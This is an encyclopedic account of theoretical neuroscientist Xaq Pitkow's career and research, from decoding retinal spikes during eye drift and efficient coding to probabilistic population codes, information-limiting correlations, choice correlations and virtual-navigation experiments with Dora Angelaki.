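# Xaq Pitkow: career and research of a theoretical neuroscientist

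## Physics at Princeton and doctoral work on the retina at Harvard

Xaq Pitkow is a theoretical neuroscientist who builds mathematical accounts of how brains reason with uncertain information. According to the Simons Foundation's short profile *Xaq Pitkow*, he studied physics at Princeton and biophysics at Harvard, then held postdoctoral posts at Columbia and the University of Rochester. In 2013 he joined the faculty of Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University, both in Houston. He is now a professor in the Neuroscience Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and associate director of the NSF AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence.

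### What the retina sends to the brain

Pitkow's doctoral research was on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Photoreceptors in the retina turn light into electrical signals, several layers of cells process those signals, and ganglion cells carry all the resulting visual information to the brain through the optic nerve. The human retina has roughly a million ganglion-cell fibres, according to Turner (2017) in *Circuit mechanisms underlying the encoding of ethologically relevant visual stimuli*.

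A ganglion cell signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size, so the information lies in how many spikes the cell fires and when. The signal is noisy. The same image shown twice produces somewhat different patterns of spikes, and the cell sometimes fires without a visual stimulus.

Each ganglion cell responds to a particular part and pattern of the image, called its receptive field. This is typically a small central patch with a surrounding ring that has the opposite effect. An "Off" cell fires when its centre darkens, and an "On" cell fires when its centre brightens. A blank grey wall has little effect on either because the centre and surround partly cancel, but a small dark spot on an Off cell's centre makes it fire strongly.

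Two signals are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together. Neighbouring points in a natural scene are strongly correlated, because a patch of sky usually sits next to more sky. Neighbouring ganglion cells can be correlated too, partly because they respond to similar parts of the scene and partly because their overlapping receptive fields share photoreceptors.

A spike doesn't identify its cause, so the brain has to work it out. Pitkow and Meister (2014), in *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems*, describe the general task as extracting the few bits that matter for behaviour from large amounts of raw sense data. Estimating hidden facts from noisy evidence is called inference, and probability theory gives a rule for it. Suppose an Off cell fires 100 spikes a second when a dark bar covers its centre and 10 a second otherwise. One spike is then ten times as likely with the bar as without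 it. If the odds of a bar were 1 to 99 beforehand (the prior), the spike raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second spike straight afterwards raises the probability to about one half.

### From the laboratory to theory

Pitkow came to neuroscience through physics. As an undergraduate he heard a talk by the physicist William Bialek, who "showed how you could use physics to understand the brain", as Pitkow recalled in a podcast interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*. His examples come from vision. People can see about the dimmest light that physics permits, and the design of the eye balances sharpness against the blur that diffraction causes. In both cases a physicist can calculate the limit and then ask how close biology comes to it.

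At Harvard, Pitkow worked with Markus Meister, who also had a doctorate in physics and who, according to Caltech, where he now teaches, was on the Harvard faculty from 1991 to 2012. At first Pitkow both recorded from neurons and ran psychophysics experiments, which measure what people can and cannot perceive. He told Middlebrooks that he got tired of things breaking for dull reasons, such as a loose wire or an old solution, and that he was not suited to such meticulous work. He was already spending most of his time at the computer rather than in the dark room, so he became a theorist. He says he is glad he did the experiments because they taught him how messy data are. The two main papers from his work with Meister both rest partly on measurements. *Xaq Pitkow, Ph.D*, an older Simons Foundation profile, dates his doctorate to 2006.

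### Seeing fine detail with a moving eye

A person with normal sight can tell an F from a P on the 20/20 line of an eye chart. The strokes that distinguish the two letters span about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, and cover only a few photoreceptors. Yet nobody's eyes hold still. Even during a steady stare they drift, and the drift carries the image over distances much larger than the strokes. Pitkow, Sompolinsky and Meister (2007), in *A Neural Computation for Visual Acuity in the Presence of Eye Movements*, asked how anyone can read the letter. (Haim Sompolinsky is a theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.)

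Any correction for the eye's movements has to come from the visual signal, because copies of the commands to the eye muscles and feedback from the muscles are accurate only to several degrees, which is hundreds of times too coarse. The visual signal is poor too, since a small, brief stimulus adds perhaps a few tens of spikes to the many hundreds that ganglion cells fire spontaneously. The brain therefore needs to know the image's path to recognise the shape, but it can't find the path without knowing which spikes came from the shape.

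Pitkow and colleagues reduced the problem to a choice between two tiny dark bars, one horizontal and one vertical. They simulated a patch of retina as a square grid of photoreceptors half an arcminute apart, each driving one Off cell. The cells fired randomly, at about 10 spikes a second in the background and up to 100 under the bar. The bar moved over the grid in a random walk whose speed matched measured eye movements.

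They then derived a decoder, a rule that estimates the stimulus from the spikes. It holds a table of probabilities, with one entry P(S, x) for every combination of orientation S and position x. At the start all the entries are equal. When the cell at position y fires, the decoder updates every entry:

P(S, x) → P(S, x) × r(S, y − x) / r₀

Here r is that cell's expected firing rate if a bar of orientation S were at x, and r₀ is the background rate. The factor is as high as ten for positions where the bar would strongly drive the cell, and one for positions far away, so nothing changes there. This is the calculation in the earlier example, done for all positions and both orientations at once.

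Between spikes the eye keeps moving, and old evidence about position goes stale. The decoder allows for this by letting the probability spread out, like ink in water:

∂P/∂t = D∇²P

In practice, each point on the grid exchanges a little probability with its four nearest neighbours. The constant D sets how fast probability spreads and should match the rate of the eye's random walk, about 100 square arcminutes per second. Both bars produce the same total firing wherever they are, so the decoder can ignore silences, which would otherwise count as evidence. After half a second, the decoder adds up the probabilities over all positions for each orientation and picks the orientation with the larger sum, so it never has to determine where the bar is.

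Spreading solves the circular problem. Because the eye moves continuously, a spike near the currently probable positions is more likely to be signal, and it affects the table more. An isolated spike elsewhere boosts entries that are already tiny, and the boost soon diffuses away.

For comparison, nine people stood four metres from bars printed on white paper and judged their orientation, with 32 trials per size and no time limit. They were right about 100% of the time on the largest bars (1 × 2 arcminutes) and about 70% on the smallest (0.5 × 1), where guessing gives 50%. The decoder scored about 90% and 60%. With 32 trials, one person's score of 70% has a standard error of about eight points, so the match is rough, but accuracy was higher on the largest bars than on the smallest for both the people and the decoder. Two simpler decoders did far worse, one designed for a motionless eye and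 the other for an image that could jump anywhere at any moment.

People beat the decoder, which is a little awkward because a near-ideal reader of retinal spikes should set an upper limit on human performance. Pitkow and colleagues offer several reasons. Real ganglion cells fire more regularly than the simulated ones, and people, unlike the decoder, could see the surrounding room shift as their eyes moved. The decoder was also less than ideal. Photoreceptors respond slowly, so each spike reflects a short stretch of the image's path, and an ideal decoder would have to track about 100 million possible paths into every position. The researchers kept the simple rule and found that it still worked.

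The rule would also be easy to implement with neurons. Each position and orientation would have its own cell, whose activity would represent the probability and multiply the effect of incoming retinal spikes. Excitatory links between neighbours with the same preferred orientation would spread the activity, and overall inhibition would limit the total. The primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, has all of these features. It also handles the two eyes separately at first, which the scheme needs because the eyes drift independently. The case that the cortex uses this rule rests on resemblance, though, and awaits a direct test. According to the paper, if the cortex does use it, cortical activity should locally amplify retinal input, and the delay of the interaction between two cells should grow with the square of the distance between them.

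#### Does the jitter help or hurt?

The paper treated eye drift mainly as a nuisance. Some movement helps, because ganglion cells soon stop responding to a frozen image, but too much spreads the signal over too many cells. For the smallest bar, the best value of D was about 3, compared with a natural value of about 100. Holding the image partly steady on the retina should therefore sharpen the finest vision.

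Later work suggests that the jitter can help people see fine detail. In *Fixational eye movements as active sensation for high visual acuity*, Nghiem, Witten and colleagues (2025) showed 17 people a letter E in one of four orientations for half a second. They used optics that cancelled the eye's own blur and tracked the image on the retina. They then compared people's answers with those of a Bayesian model that builds directly on the 2007 decoder. The model was less accurate when the eye stood still or moved much more than real eyes do. It performed nearly equally well across a broad range in between, which included people's actual drift. For letters near the limit of acuity, both the people and the model tended to do better on trials with longer drift paths.

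Both studies put the optimal drift above zero but disagree about where natural drift lies relative to it. Stimulus size may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2007 analysis, the best D grows in proportion to the stimulus's area, and the letters covered about four to thirty times the area of the smallest bar. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that partial stabilisation could still help under some conditions.

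Later recordings tested the decoder's central assumption more directly. In *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information*, Wu, Brackbill and colleagues (2024) recorded from hundreds of ganglion cells at a time in macaque retina while photographs jittered in imitation of eye drift. They then reconstructed the photographs from the spikes with the true path supplied, with the path inferred from the spikes, and on the false assumption of no movement. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the scores for one retina were 0.685, 0.677 and 0.642 respectively. The differences are small, but inferring the path recovered most of the similarity lost by ignoring movement, and the ordering was the same in all three retinas. Real spikes therefore contain enough information to correct for an unknown eye movement, as the 2007 paper had supposed based on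 simulations.

Reconstructions also improved as the jitter grew, over nearly the whole natural range. This result may not apply to reading an eye chart, because the recordings came from the peripheral retina, where drift moves the image across one or two receptive fields. In the fovea, the central region that people use for fine detail, drift moves the image across 15 to 20, and nobody can yet make comparable recordings there.

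### Why ganglion cells are mostly silent

The 2007 paper dealt with how to read the retina's output. The aim of Pitkow's other main project with Meister was to explain why that output looks the way it does. Meister had told Unger (2005), for the Harvard Magazine article *Retinal Ennui*, that the retina converts an image into neural signals, adjusts to the light level and then compresses the information for the trip to the brain. The efficient coding hypothesis, which goes back to Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961, holds that sensory neurons do this compression well, carrying as much information as their limited capacity allows. For example, if neighbouring points in a scene are nearly the same, sending both in full wastes capacity.

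In the textbook version of the theory, the receptive field should remove most of the correlation between cells. A cell subtracts the brightness of the surround from that of the centre, so it transmits only what cannot be predicted from its neighbourhood. The theory had predicted human sensitivity to patterns well, but nobody had checked whether the signals entering the optic nerve were decorrelated across space.

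Pitkow made the recordings himself at Harvard, and the results came out in 2012, when he was in Rochester. He laid isolated salamander retinas on an electrode array and recorded spikes from 103 ganglion cells in nine retinas. He showed the retinas two kinds of flicker. One was white noise, in which every square changed independently of the others. The other was "naturalistic", with the spatial and temporal correlations of natural scenes but no objects or edges.

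Under white noise, nearby cells were more correlated than the stimulus, as expected of cells that share photoreceptors. Under the naturalistic flicker they were much less correlated than the stimulus, as the theory predicted. To see what had removed the correlation, Pitkow and Meister rebuilt the signal in stages. They passed the flicker through the measured receptive-field centres alone, then added the surrounds, then compared the result with each cell's average firing over many repeats, and finally with the spikes from single trials. For cells 300 micrometres apart, correlation fell by 92% in all. The surrounds accounted for only about 25% of that fall. Random noise in the spikes, which does not help the brain, accounted for about 15%. The remaining 60% came from nonlinear processing, meaning that a cell's firing is not proportional to how well the image matches its receptive field.

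The most important nonlinearity here is a high threshold. A ganglion cell stays silent for most inputs and fires a short burst when an input matches its preferred pattern unusually well. Two cells with broadly similar inputs often fire at different times, which lowers their correlation. An On cell and an Off cell looking at the same spot almost never cross threshold together, so their negative correlation nearly disappears.

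A cell that fires rarely can transmit more information by saving its spikes for the strongest inputs than by varying its firing smoothly, because small numbers of spikes are unreliable. Most neuroscientists, including Pitkow and Meister by their own admission, had assumed that smooth variation was best. A typical salamander cell averaged 1.1 spikes a second, or about one spike in every 18 windows of 50 milliseconds, roughly the length of a burst. If the cell spreads its spikes over many different inputs, the expected counts are all close to zero and chance obscures the differences between them. A spike is a clearer signal when the cell fires only for the strongest inputs. The threshold for firing can also be too high, because a cell that almost never fires transmits almost nothing. Under these constraints, the calculated optimum was to switch between silence for 94.5% of the time and 20 spikes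 a second for the other 5.5%.

Real cells came fairly close to the theoretical maximum. The median salamander cell carried 73% of the information possible at its average firing rate, and a similar analysis of published macaque data gave 81%. The calculation assumes bright light, so that noise in the photoreceptors hardly matters, and it treats each cell on its own. The second assumption is important. In a model of several cells with similar inputs, raising the threshold lowered the correlation between them and increased the total information they carried, but also made their messages more redundant, meaning that more of what one cell conveyed was already available from the others. Low correlation is therefore poor evidence of low redundancy, although many studies had treated the two as the same.

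The flicker in these experiments also lacked the jumps that natural eyes make from place to place. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) included these jumps in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, recording from marmoset and mouse retinas while showing photographs that moved along gaze paths measured in the same species. Some ganglion cells decorrelated the scene strongly, but others hardly did. The responses of On parasol cells, a common marmoset type, were nearly as correlated as the image itself, and for close neighbours of that type more than 20% of a single cell's information could be redundant. On and Off parasol cells also fired together, the reverse of what the salamander data would suggest.

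Nonlinear processing was again responsible, but this time it raised correlation. The difference probably arises from where the nonlinearity acts. In the 2012 model, the threshold comes after a cell has added up the input from its whole receptive field. In the marmoset and mouse cells, Karamanlis and colleagues traced the effect to small subunits inside the receptive field, each with its own threshold, whose outputs the cell then sums. Such a cell responds to fine texture whether the texture is light or dark on average. When the eye lands on a detailed part of a scene, many of these cells fire at once. They were also among the most reliable cells in the recordings, so the repetition is hard to explain as protection against noise. Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that the shared bursts may signal a visual feature worth noticing.

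This does not undermine the argument that a high threshold makes good use of a single noisy fibre. But the broader idea that the retina removes redundancy during natural vision now seems true of only some cell types.

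## Columbia and Rochester: how groups of neurons carry uncertain information

Pitkow spent the next seven years as a postdoctoral researcher. Neurotree, an online family tree of academic mentors, lists him at Columbia University from 2006 to 2010 with the theorists Kenneth Miller (until 2009) and Larry Abbott, and then at the University of Rochester with Alexandre Pouget until 2013. The publications in VIICTR's *Zachary Pitkow*, a profile under his formal name, fit those dates. They include a 2010 solo paper on images in which objects hide one another, *Learning unbelievable probabilities* (2011) with Miller and Yashar Ahmadian, and several papers with Pouget from 2012 on. *Information-limiting correlations* (2014), by Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues, still lists Rochester among his affiliations, along with Baylor and Rice.

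After his papers on the signals the retina sends to the brain, Pitkow worked with Pouget on processing deeper in the brain, where thousands of neurons respond to the same feature of the world and none of them is reliable alone.

### How adding spikes multiplies evidence

A population code is information that many neurons represent jointly. In the standard account, as Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) describe it, the brain reads such a code by reducing it to a single best estimate of the stimulus. That estimate leaves out how uncertain it is. Someone who glimpses a car through fog might guess the same distance as someone who sees it in sunlight, but should rely on that guess less.

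In 2006, before Pitkow came to Rochester, Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Pouget and colleagues proposed that the activity of a population of neurons could represent a whole probability distribution, which they called a probabilistic population code. Pitkow's contribution to the Rochester work was mostly about what limits the information in a population and how to tell from recordings whether the brain uses that information well.

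For example, suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Neuron L fires twice as often when the object is on the left, and neuron R fires twice as often when it is on the right. Each L spike therefore doubles the odds of "left", and each R spike halves them. Total firing is the same either way, so silences don't change the odds, as in the eye-movement decoder. If vision produces five L spikes and two R spikes, the odds of "left" are 2³, or 8 to 1. If hearing produces three L spikes and two R spikes in a similar pair of neurons, the odds from hearing alone are 2 to 1.

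When the noise in the two senses is independent, their odds multiply, which gives 16 to 1. A downstream pair of neurons can compute this by adding the spikes. The totals are eight and four, and the difference of four gives odds of 2⁴ to 1, or 16 to 1.

This works because the spikes represent the logarithm of probability, and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. For a population with spike counts r₁, r₂ and so on, the general form is

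log P(s | r) = Σᵢ rᵢ hᵢ(s) + constant

where s is a possible state of the world and hᵢ(s) is the amount that one spike from neuron i adds to the log probability of s. For neurons with the simplest kind of random firing, hᵢ(s) is the logarithm of the neuron's average rate when s is true. The eye-movement decoder used the same arithmetic. The code also needs no separate signal for confidence, because a few spikes give a broad distribution and many spikes usually give a narrow one. The shortcut does have conditions. Both populations must use the same hᵢ, and their noise must be independent.

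### Wrong rather than noisy

People and animals respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions. In most models, this variability came from noise inside the brain. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012), Beck, Ma, Pitkow and two colleagues argued that much of the variability in complex tasks comes from imperfect inference instead.

Their first example is a politician who uses two polling companies. Company A surveys 900 people a week and company B surveys 100, so the best estimate of the approval rating gives A's figure nine times the weight of B's. A politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might take a plain average. If true approval stays at 60%, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from week to week, and the plain average about 2.6. The plain average is a fixed rule that adds no noise of its own, but it varies more because it lets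 through more of the sampling error.

The effect can be much larger. Beck and colleagues simulated two units for detecting whether a striped patch with a little noise on each pixel was tilted 5 degrees one way or the other. One unit used the best filter for the patch, and the other used a filter for stripes half as wide. After they scaled the units to give the same average response, the second unit's output had 54 times the standard deviation of the first's, so more than 98% of its variability came from the wrong filter.

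Beck and colleagues then built a network that used probabilistic population codes to locate an object by sight and sound. The output neurons' firing varied randomly around their intended rates, but with enough neurons this noise averaged out and the network came close to the theoretical limit on accuracy. When they changed the connections so that the network relied too much on the less reliable sense, accuracy dropped, and adding neurons did not restore it.

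Beck and colleagues argue that evolution would leave a brain with the wrong connections because hard problems take too long to solve exactly. Mammals, for example, have about a thousand types of smell receptor and can recognise tens of thousands of odours. Even if a brain knew exactly how odours mix, the time needed to work out which ones are present would grow exponentially with the number of candidates, so the brain must approximate. Beck and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why the optics of the eye are so poor, since better optics would help little if later approximations lose more information.

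The paper uses argument and simulations to show that imperfect inference can be the main source of variability in behaviour, but it doesn't establish that it is. A later study by Valentin Wyart and colleagues, reported by the Drugowitsch Lab (2016), did identify inference as the main source of variability in people's behaviour, ahead of noise in the senses or in the selection of actions. This supports the paper's account of where the variability arises more than its account of why, since inference can vary because it is itself noisy as well as because it follows a wrong rule.

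### Noise that more neurons cannot remove

Each output neuron in that network had independent noise, but real neurons share some of their noise, and neurons with similar preferences tend to share the most. Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed that only one pattern of these correlations limits how much information a population can convey. Without that pattern, a population can have large correlations and still gain information with every added neuron. Many neuroscientists had concluded that the correlations generally limit information, and that reducing them would help.

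Some neurons respond to the direction of a moving object. If the direction shifts by one degree, each neuron's average response rises or falls, and f′ is the list of these changes. Shared noise along f′ changes the neurons' activity in the same proportions, so it looks the same as a real shift in direction and no decoder can remove it.

The size of the ceiling follows in one step. The measure here is Fisher information, which for this purpose is one divided by the variance of the best unbiased estimate. Let I₀ be the information without the harmful noise, so that the best estimate has variance 1/I₀. Noise of strength ε along f′ has the same effect as a stimulus that jitters with variance ε. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

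1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

As the population grows, 1/I₀ shrinks towards zero and I approaches 1/ε.

If each neuron contributes 0.1 units of information and ε is 0.01, a thousand neurons carry 100 units without the shared noise and 50 with it. Ten thousand carry 1,000 units without it and about 91 with it. The shared noise limits the total to 100 units, however many neurons there are. The tenfold increase in neurons reduces the error in the estimate from about 0.14 degrees to 0.105, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.1.

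The noise that does this damage can be tiny. Suppose that a one-degree shift changes each neuron's count by one spike, and that the count has a variance of ten, which gives the 0.1 units per neuron above. The harmful noise then produces a correlation of only about 0.001 between any two neurons, which larger, harmless correlations would hide. In his 2014 talk *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Pouget admitted that nobody had found this pattern directly. Moreno-Bote and colleagues recommended looking for its effect instead, by checking whether decoders stop improving as the population grows.

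Such noise is to be expected because the cortex has far more neurons than the sense organs that feed it, and it cannot extract information that never arrived. Pitkow told Neuroscience News, in *Output of Single Neurons Can Predict Behavior on Perceptual Tests*, that the balance organs of the inner ear have only about 6,000 sensory neurons. Any error there spreads through the cortex along the same paths as the signal. According to Pouget's talk, imperfect inference is another source of noise. This connects the 2012 and 2014 papers, because a wrong rule early in processing becomes shared noise later.

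#### Does information level off in real brains?

Recordings from large groups of neurons have produced conflicting results. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues reported signs of information-limiting correlations in mice. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about depth perception in monkeys.

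Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) disagree in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*. They reanalysed recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice viewing striped patterns tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. They measured how the noise in different directions of population activity grows with the number of neurons, and how closely each direction lines up with f′, rather than fitting a curve to the information itself. The noisiest directions overlapped with the signal, but too little to impose a ceiling on the information. In the mouse they describe in most detail, information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the population would raise it by about 43%.

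They also explain how earlier studies could have found a ceiling that didn't exist. A curve of the form I₀/(1 + εI₀) can fit a limited range of data very well even if the true curve keeps rising. One published method, which discards the weaker directions of activity, produced a ceiling when they applied it to simulated neurons that had none.

This is the most serious challenge so far to the claim that the ceiling matters in practice, but it strengthens the underlying theory. Moosavi and colleagues note that the original proof covered only certain kinds of noise, and they prove more generally that if information levels off as one samples more of a fixed population, the harmful pattern must be present. They also acknowledge that information about the outside world cannot grow forever, since the retina supplies a finite amount. It remains an open question whether a real cortex is large enough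 to come near the ceiling.

### Why one neuron can predict a choice

Experimenters had known for over 25 years that a single sensory neuron sometimes predicts what an animal will decide, even when the stimulus is the same on every trial. This is surprising if thousands of neurons contribute to the decision. In *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (2015), Pitkow, Liu, Dora Angelaki, Gregory DeAngelis and Pouget set out to explain it.

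They found two possibilities. The neurons might share noise that limits their information, in which case each one resembles the whole population. Or the population might hold plenty of information that the brain reads badly because it ignores the correlations between neurons. Pitkow told Neuroscience News that limited information is like looking for a needle in a haystack, while bad reading is like looking backwards through binoculars for a needle on a clean floor.

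Choice correlation distinguishes these cases. It is the correlation between one neuron's fluctuations and the animal's estimate when the stimulus is fixed. Let θ be the standard deviation of the animal's estimate, and θₖ the standard deviation of an estimate from neuron k alone. Each is also a threshold, the stimulus difference at which judgments based on that estimate are correct 68% of the time.

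Now suppose the brain decodes optimally. Mixing in a little extra weight from neuron k cannot then improve the estimate, and for that to hold, the covariance between the neuron's estimate and the animal's must be exactly θ². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the choice correlation:

Cₖ = θ² / (θ θₖ) = θ / θₖ

If a monkey's threshold is 2 degrees and a neuron's is 10, the neuron's choice correlation should be 0.2. With 10,000 equally good and independent neurons, each neuron's threshold would be a hundred times the animal's, and the choice correlation would be 0.01, too small to measure. So easily measured choice correlations suggest that something limits the information behind the decision.

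As Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, the formula also has a practical advantage because researchers can test it one neuron at a time, without recording the whole population or measuring its correlations.

The 2015 data came from monkeys that judged whether they were moving slightly to the left or to the right. The team examined neurons in the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei, which handle balance signals deep in the brain, and in two areas of the cortex, MSTd and VIP. In the nuclei and MSTd, choice correlations were consistent with near-optimal decoding and information-limiting noise. In Pitkow's summary, the monkeys' brains were not throwing information away, and single neurons performed only slightly worse than the whole animal.

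VIP neurons predicted choices better than MSTd neurons did, yet inactivating VIP did not impair the monkeys' judgements, while inactivating MSTd did. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* explains that a neuron can predict a choice without helping to cause it, because its activity may be correlated with that of neurons that do contribute. The decision may also feed back to the sensory area. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) separated stimulus-related from choice-related activity and found that MSTd responses mainly reflected sensory input, while choice-related signals dominated in VIP.

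Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, with Pitkow as senior author, used both choice correlations and the effects of inactivation to try to work out how much weight the brain would have to give each area. The answer depended on the noise, and the same data fitted a brain that relied either too much or too little on VIP. They proposed measuring choice correlations in one area while the other is inactive, which should distinguish these possibilities.

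The answer may differ between mice and monkeys. World Wide's *Downstream Decoders* describes recordings of up to 50,000 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex. A decoder could use their activity to distinguish orientations 0.35 degrees apart, almost 100 times better than mice do in behavioural tests. The information seems to be there without the animal using it, which fits the 2012 argument better than a limit on the information in visual cortex would. Both results could be right, because the task, species and brain area all differ from those of the 2015 study.

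The 2015 test covers decoders that take a weighted sum of neurons' responses. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (2021), Yang, Walker and colleagues, again including Pitkow, extended it to decoders that use more complicated features, such as the product of two neurons' activity. They argue that each feature's choice correlation is large enough to measure, even though there are so many features, because here too information-limiting noise makes them redundant.

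### Rival codes for probability

None of this establishes that the brain uses probabilistic population codes. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) compares them with two competing theories. Pitkow and Beck co-wrote the paper, which came from a "generative adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of rival theories write together.

The rivals share a definition of what it means to represent a probability distribution. Neural activity does so if it both maps to the distribution and is used by later stages of the brain in line with that mapping and the rules of probability. Without the second condition, the retina would qualify, because an outside observer can always apply Bayes' rule to its spikes.

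| Code | What the activity represents | What it makes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic population code | Log probabilities | Multiplying, to combine independent evidence |
| Distributed distributional code | Probabilities, or averages taken over them | Adding, to combine alternative possibilities |
| Neural sampling code | One possible interpretation at a time | Reading a probability from how often each interpretation occurs |

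The middle row is the least intuitive. Suppose each neuron's firing rate is proportional to the probability that an object is in one particular patch of space. The probability that the object is in either of two patches is then proportional to the sum of the two neurons' rates. A code based on logarithms would have to undo the logarithms before adding. But combining sight with sound now requires multiplying rates, which the logarithmic code does by simple addition.

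In a sampling code, a brain that judges "left" to be 80% likely would have activity that corresponds to "left" about 80% of the time and to "right" the rest of the time. Variability that looks like noise would then be part of the calculation.

Pitkow sees the two distributional codes as complementary. Because reasoning constantly needs both addition and multiplication, he told Middlebrooks, researchers who find one code will probably find the other, with the brain switching between them. He has worked on both codes, and Haefner and colleagues list a 2012 paper of his among the proposals for distributed distributional codes. He also allows that different parts of the brain may do different things.

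Experiments have not settled the matter, partly because the camps have often been explaining different things. One group models the orientation of a line, while another models the set of small features that make up an image. According to Pitkow, Haefner has shown that a single simulated system can be a sampling code for image features and also look like a probabilistic population code to someone who analyses it in terms of orientation. Haefner and colleagues write that few studies compare several codes directly.

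A researcher can invent a prior that makes almost any behaviour look like ideal reasoning, a problem Pitkow calls "Bayesian just-so stories". Choices depend on goals as well as beliefs, which adds more ambiguity. Pitkow's remedy is to commit to one set of assumptions about the world, then test whether the model still works in a new situation.

He would apply a similar test to the brain. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma found that ordinary neural networks trained on tasks with uncertain evidence develop probabilistic solutions without being designed to. Pitkow doesn't consider this strong support for a Bayesian brain, because such a network has to learn the principle afresh for every task. A brain with a built-in tendency to reason probabilistically should improve at new problems after practicing old ones.

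## Houston: inferring what an animal believes, with Dora Angelaki

In 2013 Pitkow started his own group in Houston, with a post in neuroscience at Baylor College of Medicine and a joint appointment in electrical and computer engineering at Rice University. Advertising for postdocs and graduate students that June, he wrote that the group's main aim was to develop theories of what neural networks compute, especially how they infer properties of the world from ambiguous evidence. At Baylor he also began a long collaboration with Andreas Tolias on vision and AI. The work on beliefs grew out of a separate collaboration with Dora Angelaki, a co-author of the 2015 paper on choice correlations.

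Pitkow argued for harder experiments in his grant proposals. From 2016 to 2021 he held a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career faculty. In its abstract, reproduced on Neurotree, he objected that existing analyses suit tasks so simple that an animal could do them without a brain if its sense organs were wired directly to its muscles. Foraging is different because the animal has to keep track of food it can't see. An earlier NSF grant with Angelaki (2014 to 2016) was for recording from four brain areas in mice as they foraged in virtual reality. VIICTR lists Pitkow as principal investigator on two longer National Institutes of Health projects, one on foraging in an uncertain environment (2015 to 2020) and one on continuous control in virtual-reality foraging (2020 to 2025).

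### Steering to a target that has vanished

Angelaki's laboratory, which had moved to New York University by 2020, measures how people and monkeys steer, where they look and how their neurons respond. None of these measurements directly shows the subject's estimate of where it is. Pitkow's theory provides candidates for that estimate, which the researchers can compare with eye movements and neural activity.

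In their main task, a disc called a "firefly" appears briefly on the ground of a virtual plain, then vanishes. The subject steers to the remembered spot with a joystick that controls forward and turning speed, and stops when it thinks it has arrived. The ground is made of small elements that disappear too soon to serve as landmarks but still produce optic flow, the streaming of the image past a moving observer. The subject has to estimate its speed from this flow and add it up over time to get its position, a process called path integration.

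In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration* (2018), Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues gave people this task without feedback. The participants generally went too far. One possible reason is leaky memory, in which the running total of distance fades, so people underestimate how far they have travelled. The other is a prior for slow speeds. If the brain expects slow movement and the optic flow is noisy, its best estimate of speed will be too low.

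Both errors cause overshooting, but the overshoot grows differently with distance. Someone who travels at 2 metres a second but always perceives 80% of that speed will stop at 5 metres for a target at 4 metres and at 10 metres for a target at 8, overshooting by 25% both times. If they instead perceive the speed correctly but their running total of distance leaks away at a tenth of its value per second, they will stop at about 4.5 metres for the near target and 10.2 metres for the far one, so the overshoot rises from 12% to 28%.

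The 2018 study fitted both explanations to people's stopping points and found that the slow-speed prior fit better. In the model, people stop where they have the best chance of a reward. Their uncertainty about position grows as they travel, so on a long enough journey, stopping short of the target gives them a better chance. The model therefore predicted that overshooting would turn into undershooting at long distances, and a further experiment confirmed this. The confirmed prediction is better evidence for the model than the original fit, because the reversal was not in the data used to fit the model.

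Feedback removes most of the bias quickly. In a later experiment, five people without feedback travelled on average 1.21 times the correct distance. With feedback the figure fell to 0.95, and it stayed close to one (1.03) after the feedback stopped. They may have revised their expectations about speed, or kept misjudging their speed but learned to stop sooner.

People's expectations about the controls also affect how they navigate. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) changed the joystick from trial to trial, so that it sometimes controlled speed and sometimes acceleration. People adapted only partly, and a mistaken estimate of how the joystick worked explained their errors well.

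### Eyes that follow an invisible target

A subject's stopping point shows its belief only at the end of a trial, so Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, looked for a continuous measure. They tracked the eyes of three trained monkeys and five people during the firefly task. As a subject approaches a target on the ground, the target moves down and towards the middle of the subject's view. The researchers calculated where the eyes would point on each trial if they stayed on the target after it vanished, and compared this with where they actually pointed.

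Their tracking index is the square root of the share of variation in eye position that the prediction explains, so an index of one would mean perfect tracking. Just after the target vanished, the index was 0.73 for monkeys and 0.71 for people. In the last half second of steering, it was 0.35 for monkeys and 0.18 for people. Both were still above chance, but the target's true position explained only about 12% of the variation in the monkeys' gaze and 3% in the people's.

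Some decline is expected if the eyes follow the believed position, because the belief drifts away from the truth. Gaze should then also be more accurate on trials where the subject steers well, and it was. The index at the end of the trial was 0.19 higher in monkeys and 0.13 higher in people when they had stopped close enough to the target. Across individual trials, however, the correlation between gaze error and stopping error was only 0.14, compared with 0.04 in a shuffled control. Gaze therefore contains some information about a subject's belief, but indicates it only imprecisely on any one trial.

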